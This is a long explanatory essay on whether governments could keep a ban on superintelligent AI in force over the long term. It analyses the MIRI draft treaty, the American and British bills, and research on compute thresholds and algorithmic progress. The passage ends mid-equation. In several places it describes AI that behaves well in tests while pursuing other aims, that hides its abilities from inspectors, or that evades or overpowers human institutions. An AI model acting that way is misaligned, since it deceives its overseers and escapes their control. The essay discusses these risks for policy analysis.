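# Could Governments Ban the Development of Superintelligent AI for Good?

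## The question and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI system that is much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies have said they intend to build it, and since 2023 a growing number of scientists, campaigners and politicians have asked governments to ban it. The most thorough proposals would also ban much of the research and hardware that could lead to it, for as long as the danger lasts. Whether governments should impose such a ban is a separate question from whether governments run by humans, who retire and lose elections, could keep it in force for decades or centuries. Someone could consistently think that governments should impose a ban but couldn't maintain it for that long.

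### What a ban would try to stop

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers called weights. A developer starts with random weights and runs the network on a piece of data, such as the opening of a sentence. The computer then measures how far the network's guess at the next word is from the real one and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can write software or answer exam questions. The developer still has no description of how it does so, only a very long list of numbers, and working out what those numbers compute is a research field of its own.

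Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Most proposals for a ban would limit it, because a very large training run needs a very large number of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban. Its *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, the first of which was GPT-4. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations (algorithmic progress), and chip makers keep lowering the price of each operation.

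The fear behind the proposals arises because developers can train a behaviour without knowing what produces it. A network may behave well in every test because it has the aims its developers wanted, or because it has other aims and behaving well serves them for now. With most technologies, engineers can learn by trial and error. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for *TIME* magazine, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that they could not do this with a system far smarter than its makers, because the first failure would kill everyone. His view of the odds of extinction is extreme. Many who want a ban put them lower, or worry more about mass unemployment, lost liberties and war.

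Others think the fear is mistaken. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) pointed out that GPT-4 already seemed to grasp most of the nuances of human morality, which earlier writers had expected to be very hard to convey to a machine. That dispute matters for whether a ban is worth having, but it doesn't settle how long one would last.

### Pauses and bans

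A temporary pause is a halt that ends on a fixed date or when a stated condition is met. The best-known proposal for one is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks. It called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

An indefinite ban has no fixed end date and may or may not last. One example is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the book Yudkowsky wrote with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Its parties would prevent superintelligence "under present conditions", which leaves room for conditions to change.

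A permanent ban is one that its makers never intend to lift. Few people ask for one for AI. The closest precedent is the computer scientist Bill Joy's 2000 proposal that humanity give up certain technologies altogether.

A pause is in effect an indefinite ban if nobody knows how to meet the stated condition for ending it, and an indefinite ban is in effect permanent if no later government sees a reason to lift it. Barnett thinks a pause is likely to become indefinite in this way. If regulators required AI companies to prove a new system safe, he doubts that anyone could meet the standard for decades, "or perhaps even centuries", because a system might hide its intentions even under close examination.

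### From relinquishment to the Statement on Superintelligence

Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems when he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* (2000). He was alarmed that the products of robotics (in which he included intelligent machines), genetic engineering and nanotechnology might copy themselves. He rejected defensive shields because he thought building them would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. He proposed "relinquishment" instead, which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but very little to duplicate, so a country that develops them first makes them easier for its enemies to obtain.

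Joy acknowledged the difficulty in a few paragraphs that anticipated much of the later argument over durability. Nuclear technology had divided fairly well into civilian and military uses, and bomb tests release radioactivity that instruments can detect. The newer technologies are harder to divide this way, companies develop them for profit, and ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining and can be copied freely. Enforcing relinquishment would therefore require inspection on an unprecedented scale, and he expected people to strongly resist the loss of privacy.

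Twenty-three years later, the subject had narrowed to AI and the demands had become specific. Yudkowsky refused to sign the six-month letter because he thought it asked for too little. He reasoned that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first notion of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, the most famous call for an indefinite ban, he asked for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and a readiness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also wanted a ceiling on training compute that would be lowered over the years, because a fixed limit would become less effective as training methods improved.

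That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing AI, which Scott Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. The organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month version. Most people thought the companies would need longer than that to prepare their next large model anyway. Another problem was compute overhang. Chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends developers can use all the accumulated computing power at once, and capability jumps suddenly instead of rising gradually. Participants defended pauses that would start just before AI became dangerous, pauses that would last until a regulator was ready, a total stop, and no pause at all. They disagreed less about how long a pause could last. Most thought any pause would have to end once ordinary computers became good enough to train a dangerous system, though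 Alexander could imagine a total stop gaining a few decades. David Manheim, one of the participants, was surprised at how many opponents were attacking something different from what supporters had in mind.

The proposal with the widest backing came two years later. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. By July 2026 the institute counted 71,390 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon on the American right, and Susan Rice, who was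 Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #65* that no broader group had ever signed an open letter on the subject.

How much they agreed to is less clear. Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His remark appears in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the version of the launch announcement now on the institute's website. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a sympathetic commentary, interprets the statement as a way to make a shared opinion visible without calling for any particular near-term policy.

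The Statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition, so on paper it is a temporary pause. But the signers gave no date and named no body to judge when scientists agree or the public consents. A commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS) similarly criticizes the AI company Anthropic for later calling for a slowdown without spelling out what research would have to achieve before work could resume. The more detailed proposals are also open-ended. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft of November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting dangerous development until it can proceed without the risks that worry them. How durable the ban must be depends on whether that takes two years or a century.

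### The argument that no ban can last

The sceptical case runs through five steps. The first four are premises and the fifth is the conclusion.

1. The ban must cover research and hardware as well as products. A law against selling or using superintelligence comes too late if the danger begins when somebody builds it. And if research and chip-making carry on freely, building it becomes a short, cheap step that a small group could take before anyone noticed.

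2. Enforcement gets harder with time. As methods and chips improve, a project that once needed a huge data centre needs a smaller one, and inspectors have more places to search.

3. Governments and their aims change. The ban depends on a restrictive government, meaning one that prohibits the development of superintelligence and enforces the prohibition. Sooner or later an AI-friendly government, one that permits or promotes that development, may take its place by election, coup or a gradual change of opinion.

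4. One long enough lapse suffices. The enforcers have to succeed every year and in every country capable of the work. The builders have to succeed once, and no later government can count on undoing the result.

5. So over a long enough time the ban fails.

The step to the conclusion hides an assumption, which a little arithmetic brings out. Call the chance per year that a ban still in force ends in that year its hazard rate. At a constant 1 percent, the chance that the ban survives a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and the chance that it survives three centuries is about 5 percent. Any constant rate above zero takes the figure towards nothing eventually. But suppose the rate starts at 1 percent and halves every fifty years, as it might if people came to take the ban for granted. Then the ban has a little under an even chance of never ending at all. A hazard rate that starts low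 enough and falls fast enough would amount to lock-in, a state of affairs very likely to persist for a very long time. The argument therefore needs the pressures in premises 2 and 3 to keep the yearly risk from dwindling away. (These percentages are illustrations, not estimates.)

### Who disputes which step

Barnett accepts the first two premises, and his estimates of how fast training costs fall are among the sceptics' main evidence. He also accepts the fourth: without very strong global coordination, any nation could break the agreement and grow immensely rich. He objects to the third, or at least to the direction it assumes. He thinks governments that begin a pause tend to prolong it. Germany's government, for example, suspended nuclear power for three months in 2011 and ended up phasing it out. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose open-ended restrictions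 that held back advanced AI for more than ten years. By "advanced AI" he means systems that cheaply automate nearly all intellectual labour, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

Barnett argues that a ban will fail in the long run unless something like a worldwide police state enforces it. Such a state, if stable, might come to see technological standstill as natural and never lift the ban. He doesn't find a permanent ban especially plausible, but he raises it because it would be the kind of catastrophe a ban is supposed to prevent. He offers both possibilities as reasons not to campaign for an indefinite pause.

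MIRI's researchers accept the conclusion, though they might seem the obvious people to attack it. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the same *If Anyone Builds It* website as the draft treaty, answers "No". Yudkowsky and Soares expect that, given enough time, researchers will find much more efficient ways to build AI, or some rogue group will get round the rules. They think keeping the regime for ever would take draconian control over what people think and do, and would be a poor choice even if it did not. But they reject a sixth step that critics often leave unstated: that a ban is not worth having if it must end. They want a ban to last several decades, long enough for biotechnology to produce people much more intelligent than today's researchers. Those people might then manage the transition to superintelligence safely. On the second premise, MIRI differs from the sceptics in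 degree. It would have an international body revise the compute limits and restrict research into better methods to slow the decay, but it does not claim these measures would stop it.

Historians of technological restraint study deliberate decisions not to develop or use technologies that seem feasible and useful. They question the assumption, in the third and fourth premises, that if governments keep changing and the potential gain is large, one of them will eventually pursue it. In *Paths Untaken*, Matthijs Maas (2022) argues that governments have often passed up such gains, as did most of the states that considered or began nuclear weapons programmes. He argues that people underestimate how often this happens because weapons that were built are far better known than those that were not. When people do learn of an abandoned project, he adds, they tend to assume that it could never have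 worked.

Maas, a legal scholar, claims only that the historical record should make people "slightly more optimistic" about restraint. He wrote this in *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, a version of the essay for an online forum, where he added that he was not yet recommending restraint for AI. He also considered AI a hard case, because earlier projects were easier to drop when they promised no profit until the end, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them, and he found those features weak or missing in AI. His more recent work concerns how governance might cope with the changes that premises 2 and 3 describe. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of his 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, he wants international rules that can withstand shifts in the technology, the law and world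 politics.

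## What a government would have to prohibit

The sceptics' first premise is that a ban must cover research and hardware as well as products. Whether that is true depends on what an inspector can see at each stage of building an AI system. Developers need training methods, chips, and a long stretch of computation to produce a finished model. A government can intervene at any of these stages, but it would miss some activity at each one.

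### Where a ban can take hold

Rules about finished systems are the easiest to write. Inspectors could demand access to a model, test it and compare the results with a legal limit. But by then the model would already exist, and it might hide its abilities during the test. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so confiscating the developer's copy would not remove the others. In the MIRI draft agreement, Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training according to what the resulting system could do, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it.

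Inspectors inside a data centre can catch a large training run earlier by reading the training code, checking the planned number of operations and measuring the power the machines draw. They would miss runs that fit on a few machines, and improvements that involve no training. A company can often get better answers from an existing model by letting it compute for longer on each question or by giving it better instructions.

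Chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can easily find a data centre with 100,000 top-end AI chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Some proposals would restrict only the buildings. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would halt the construction and upgrading of new AI data centres. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the halt would last until Congress passed AI legislation that expressly ended it. Such a rule is simple to enforce because a building site is hard to hide. But companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, and researchers could keep looking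 for methods that need fewer chips.

Research is the hardest of these to detect. A government can see published papers, grants and job advertisements, but not a few people working on an idea with ordinary computers. The first evidence of forbidden research would often be an unfamiliar method in someone's training code. Scher and colleagues still propose restricting research, because if governments limited only computation, developers could advance AI through better methods.

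### Members and training limits in the MIRI draft

The draft is a treaty in numbered articles, with a commentary on each. It describes most of its figures as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

Article I commits each member not to develop superintelligence "by any means". It also forbids activities that materially advance towards it, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI whose superhuman abilities would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that, so if anyone breaks the training limits without authorisation, the members will presume that the aim was superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to count operations, which they can do, rather than judge what the system might have become.

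Under Article III, any state may join the agreement, but an Executive Council consisting at first of the United States and China governs it. A technical body under a Director-General maintains the detailed limits and reports to the Council. In an emergency the Director-General can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Each Council member has a veto, so a member that had lost its enthusiasm for the ban could block every tightening of the limits without withdrawing from the agreement.

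Article IV contains the compute thresholds:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer discloses all code and data beforehand and uses only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both consent |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, though the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
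| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is below the amount of training compute some developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released before the draft, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. By mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and the weights of many were public. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using these public models. They set the separate limit on further training to stop anyone substantially improving them.

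### Chips and how people use them

Article V measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Members would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days. Companies could keep ownership of their chips and often leave them where they were.

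Anyone could keep 16 H100s or fewer without declaring them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which they consider too slow to be practical. At that rate, they would reach 10^23, the limit on further training, in about ten weeks. The small-cluster rule would therefore work fairly well to stop people training a large model from scratch, but poorly to stop them modifying a powerful model that has already been released.

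Article VI covers the chip factories. The supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to one another fairly freely, but the Council would have to agree to each sale of chip-making equipment, so that a country could not join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The Council could also cap yearly production to prevent any member from accumulating enough chips to develop superintelligent AI quickly after withdrawing.

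Article VII covers what the chips are used for. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power and rerun work that operators had declared. They could also use the fact that training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one (inference), so a data centre with slow cables can serve existing chatbots but can't easily train new ones. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

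This works only while inference is harmless. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence by doing research themselves. They warned that if models reached that point, inspectors would have to monitor what people used them for, which would be more intrusive and might be impossible. In September 2026, American legislators stated as fact in a press release that AI models can "automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, an agreement signed now would need more monitoring than the draft provides.

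### Research, penalties and what stays legal

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose systems, including methods that greatly reduce the computation required
- ways to train across scattered machines or to evade the compute thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Efficient chips are on the list partly because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. A division of the technical body would decide which restricted research projects may continue under supervision and which must stop. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

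Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their main American precedent for such restrictions is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

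Under Article IX, members would check one another's researchers. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where they found jobs and place auditors in some organisations. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. Tracking that group is feasible, but millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and any of them could come up with a new approach. Each country would set its own penalties, which would have to deter violations. A footnote suggests that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

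Article X offers asylum to whistleblowers and allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, with entry within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. The Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Taken literally, this lets the United States or China block an inspection on its own soil, and the other would have to rely on its spies. The draft partly addresses this by having both countries run independent verification efforts. Members could use sanctions against serious violators and, as a last resort, other means of disrupting their work.

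Much of the AI industry would remain legal. People could continue to use the models that existed when the agreement began, train small ones without permission and develop AI for particular applications such as drug discovery or robotics. The paper considers a harsher version that would scrap existing chips and the factories that make them, so a country that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. It rejects this version on the grounds that inspectors could track chips well enough for countries to keep the benefits of using them.

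They believed in November 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it straight away, though they saw no political will to do so. They also list ways it could fail. Besides the gradual improvement in methods, a single discovery might suddenly cut the computation required. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, cut it by a factor of about seven. A country outside the agreement could also host a secret project, or a member state could back one. Even the suspicion of such a project could end the ban, if a government decided that it was safer to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence itself.

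### The American bill

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced AI". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The department would also monitor leading models and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

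The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence during September. They announced the bill on the 3rd, before releasing its full text, and published a one-page summary. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as the summary is titled, applied the term to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and to systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Their release on the day of introduction, which survives as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both definitions also cover any system that could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. Press accounts differ because some follow the summary and others the release.

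The change greatly affects models that already exist. The sponsors credit current models with hacking into computers and creating new viruses. Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could plausibly call a chatbot superintelligence if it drafted contracts about as well as an ordinary lawyer and wrote software about as well as an ordinary programmer, because it would match human performance at a broad range of tasks. Under that reading, the department would have to destroy products that people use every day. The temporary pause would also apply to little, because most of the advanced models it was meant for would fall under the permanent ban.

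Under the later wording, the same chatbot probably does not count as superintelligence. It would count once it surpassed people in most domains, but there is no agreed list of domains, and "human" could mean an average adult or a leading specialist. If the standard were an average adult, a court might find that the strongest models of 2026 already met the definition or came close. Both wordings set a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence.

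Neither the summary nor the release gives a compute threshold or defines "advanced AI", so a company planning a training run could not tell from them whether it had to stop.

### The British bill

The British proposal avoids comparisons with human intelligence. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, drafted it and had published it by 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law.

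ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers have not fully specified. Such a system is a superintelligence if it can seriously damage British security because it can overpower, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A court would not have to decide how many domains there are or which humans to use for comparison. But adaptive malware that could paralyse police computers might qualify even if it could do nothing else. MIRI's definition is much narrower because it requires the ability to destroy humanity.

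Nobody wants to test whether a system could defeat the army, so most of the bill concerns "precursors". Suppliers must keep records of precursor resources, which include computing power, but the bill leaves the quantities to ministers. It also names four precursor skills: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human control.

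Under the bill, any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence. Many ordinary businesses would like an AI that earns revenue by itself, and improving one could be a crime. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court must order the destruction of the relevant weights and code.

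The bill also outlaws automated AI research, in which an AI system shapes the goals or methods of the research without a person approving them before each material stage. There seems to be a loophole, because the bill disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for precursor skills but has no such phrase in its definition of automated research. A company might argue that it had complied with the law because an employee clicked "approve" at every stage, though a court might reject that argument.

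Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model without letting its owner watch. They could not use these powers to enter a private home. That exemption matters little while dangerous training requires a data centre, but it would matter more if smaller hardware were enough.

### Four hard cases

A network that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins far better than any human would probably be legal under all three texts. Scher and colleagues explicitly permit drug discovery, the network outperforms people in only one domain, and it could not defeat the police. The difficulty is that its makers might invent a training method that works equally well for general-purpose systems. Google researchers introduced the transformer in a paper about machine translation, which looked like a specific application at the time. The MIRI draft would require a protein laboratory to report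 such a discovery and keep it contained. The permission for applied research therefore depends on scientists recognising such a result and being willing to contain it. ControlAI's bill would reduce their liability for an accidental discovery if they had taken precautions and reported it.

Research into how existing models work poses the opposite problem, since supporters of a ban want more of it. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting their restrictions after years of successful work on alignment, which means giving AI systems the aims their makers intend. That work includes understanding what a network computes. But someone who finds out how a network solves a problem may also see how to train a smaller network to solve it. Under ControlAI's bill, a person accused of deliberate development could not use the defence that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". A scientist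 without that intention could still commit an offence through recklessness. If her findings materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume that there had been a substantial risk, and the dispute would be over whether she had considered it properly. Sanders and Casar want their department to oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, which requires this kind of research, but their summary includes no exemption for it.

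The MIRI draft would forbid some university teaching. It bans teaching prohibited research, and the research it restricts consists of improvements. A lecturer could presumably still explain how a neural network learns, but a graduate seminar on recent ways to cut training costs would probably be illegal. Officials may also reclassify a topic when conditions change, so a course that was legal one year might be illegal the next. They could do nothing about what former students already know, and about 4.8 million people have taken the computer scientist Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course.

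The last case is an AI that is not a neural network but a program built from explicit logical rules, as many were before neural networks became dominant. Programmers write its behaviour directly, so there may be no training run for the MIRI thresholds to limit. The restrictions on research could still apply, since Scher and colleagues deliberately include other approaches to AI if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. The team would be much harder to find, as it might be a few people with ordinary computers. Under ControlAI's definition, the team could claim that it had specified the program's behaviour in advance by writing the rules, though this defence would weaken once the program did something the team had not foreseen. The American definition depends only on what a system can do, so the method would make no difference.

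### Why neural networks are the wrong boundary

A ban on research into neural networks, which all the leading systems use, might seem simpler but would be too broad. It would halt work on protein structure, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, and on ways of understanding or controlling the models people already use. Scher and colleagues worry that even their own definition of AI could cover spellcheckers and image recognition, and they would narrow it further.

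A ban on neural network research would also be too narrow. Chip designers could continue to make training cheaper, and engineers could still connect existing models to better tools without studying the networks. Researchers would have a strong reason to look for other ways to produce the same abilities. Scher and colleagues expect alternatives to use far less computing power than neural networks, so the controls on chips would do little to stop one that worked.

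A workable ban has to define prohibited research by what it makes possible, which changes as the science does. This is why both the MIRI draft and the British bill let officials add techniques, skills and thresholds later. Officials must keep revising the scope for as long as the ban lasts, and they need enough technical knowledge to recognise a dangerous line of research even though the law forbids anyone from pursuing it to find out where it leads.

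## Why a fixed ban weakens as hardware and methods improve

If officials never changed the numbers in the MIRI draft, the ban would weaken for two reasons. Algorithmic progress would let a developer who stayed under 10^24 FLOP build a better system each year. And as computation got cheaper, more people could afford the equivalent of 16 H100s, which the draft lets anyone keep undeclared.

### The argument in 2023

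Matthew Barnett made the sceptics' case from these two trends in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Barnett estimated that if an international ban made computer hardware about ten times as expensive, continued progress in hardware might bring the price back to its old level in only a decade. His arithmetic is right, since a tenfold fall takes a little over three halvings. But he assumed that chips would keep improving at the usual rate during a ban meant to stop that improvement.

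He thought better methods were a bigger problem. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months, a 2.5-fold drop each year. Most of this progress seemed to come from small experiments and freely available papers, which are harder to police than chip factories.

Barnett also did not expect the cost to stop falling at a level that only governments could afford. The human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts. From one estimate of how much computation it performs, he inferred that 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train a human-level system. MIRI's draft sets its upper limit at that amount of computation, which cost about $1 million in 2023.

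### How fast methods are improving

For some time, the usual estimate was that the compute a language model needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year. This estimate came from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The study found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

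Ho's next estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), was higher. Most benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) become too easy within a few years, which makes it difficult to compare models over longer periods. The researchers therefore combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. To estimate how much capability extra compute adds, they compared models that one company had trained in the same way but with different amounts of compute. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods and data.

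Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by 6× a year. The estimate depends heavily on which family of models they use for the comparison. The first two generations of Meta's Llama models give 4× to 5×, Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range runs from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×. Ho later put his best guess at 10×, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2× and 50×, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, the research organisation where he works. He added that his answer might change from day to day.

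The highest estimates measure how quickly other developers catch up after one reaches a new level of capability. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher chose a score on an index of ten benchmarks and listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier one. He then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the required compute fell. Across a range of scores, the median was 16× per year and the weighted average was about 60×.

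The separate lines ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year. In the comments on the forum version of Scher's post, a critic argued that this spread showed that the method was unreliable. Scher replied that the spread only made any single number doubtful, and that his own forecast for the following year was 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×. The critic's own forecast for one capability level implied a fall of about 13× in a year, which is within Scher's interval, though the critic thought this measure would overstate real progress.

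Developers can catch up so quickly partly because of distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities using 3 percent of its training compute. The catch-up figures are a poor guide to when somebody could first build superintelligence, because there would be no existing one to distil. They are a better guide to how quickly abilities that the largest models already have, such as hacking, will spread to people with modest equipment.

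### How long a fixed limit lasts

Let R0 be the compute that a dangerous system would require with today's methods, and let g be the factor by which better methods reduce that requirement each year. After t years the requirement is

R(t) = R0 / g^t

and the time it takes to fall by a factor F is ln F / ln g.

Suppose superintelligence would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. (Nobody knows the real figure.) That is 10,000 times the limit in MIRI's draft, so a developer could build it without exceeding the limit once the requirement had fallen by a factor of 10,000. The cost in money would fall faster than the number of operations, because each operation also gets cheaper. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites a recent rate for hardware of about 1.3× a year. (He is a MIRI researcher and a different person from Matthew Barnett.)

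| Yearly gain from better methods (g) | Years until the operations needed fall 10,000-fold | Years until the cost falls 10,000-fold, if hardware also improves by 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 66 | 23 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

The rate of progress matters much more than the starting point. If the true requirement were 10^30 FLOP, a hundred times higher, each figure for operations would rise by only 50%. Lowering g from 3 to 1.15 multiplies the time by eight. Cheaper hardware makes a large difference only when methods improve slowly.

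### Would methods improve as fast under a ban?

If research slowed to one-eighth of its former speed, a yearly gain of 3× would fall to 1.15×. The sceptics' second premise is weakest on whether a ban could slow research that much, because all the published estimates come from a period when research was free and money was plentiful. A serious ban would end the growth in compute and staff seen in that period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about 5× a year. Staff numbers at AI laboratories have grown by roughly 140 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

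The best evidence that this would matter comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Ho's 2024 study implied that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed the improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Together, the improvements they tested made the model less than 10 times more efficient.

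They then trained models of different sizes and found that one invention, the transformer, had a larger effect in larger models. It was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older network design, at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that it was about 350 times as efficient. Together with a better way of dividing compute between model size and data, the transformer accounted for 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from companies using these two on ever larger machines.

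People working at a small scale gained much less from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues think that at around 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved by only 20× in a decade, compared with 32× for hardware. At that rate, about 1.35× a year, better methods would take 31 years to cut the compute needed 10,000-fold. They suggest that regulatory limits on compute could slow progress substantially. Developers would lose the extra gains that come with scale, and they might overlook an advance as important as the transformer if it looked unremarkable in a small test.

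But the study's experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so its figures for 2023 are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic, and notes that recent models improved over a year in which training compute grew little. The study also leaves out most of what developers do after the main training run, including the training that teaches models to reason at length. And the MIRI draft would still let approved developers train with up to 10^24 FLOP. The transformer already brings large gains at that scale, and the ban would only stop them from growing.

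A model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, gives an idea of how much could depend on experiments. Let A be the efficiency of the available methods and E the compute that researchers spend on experiments. Then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

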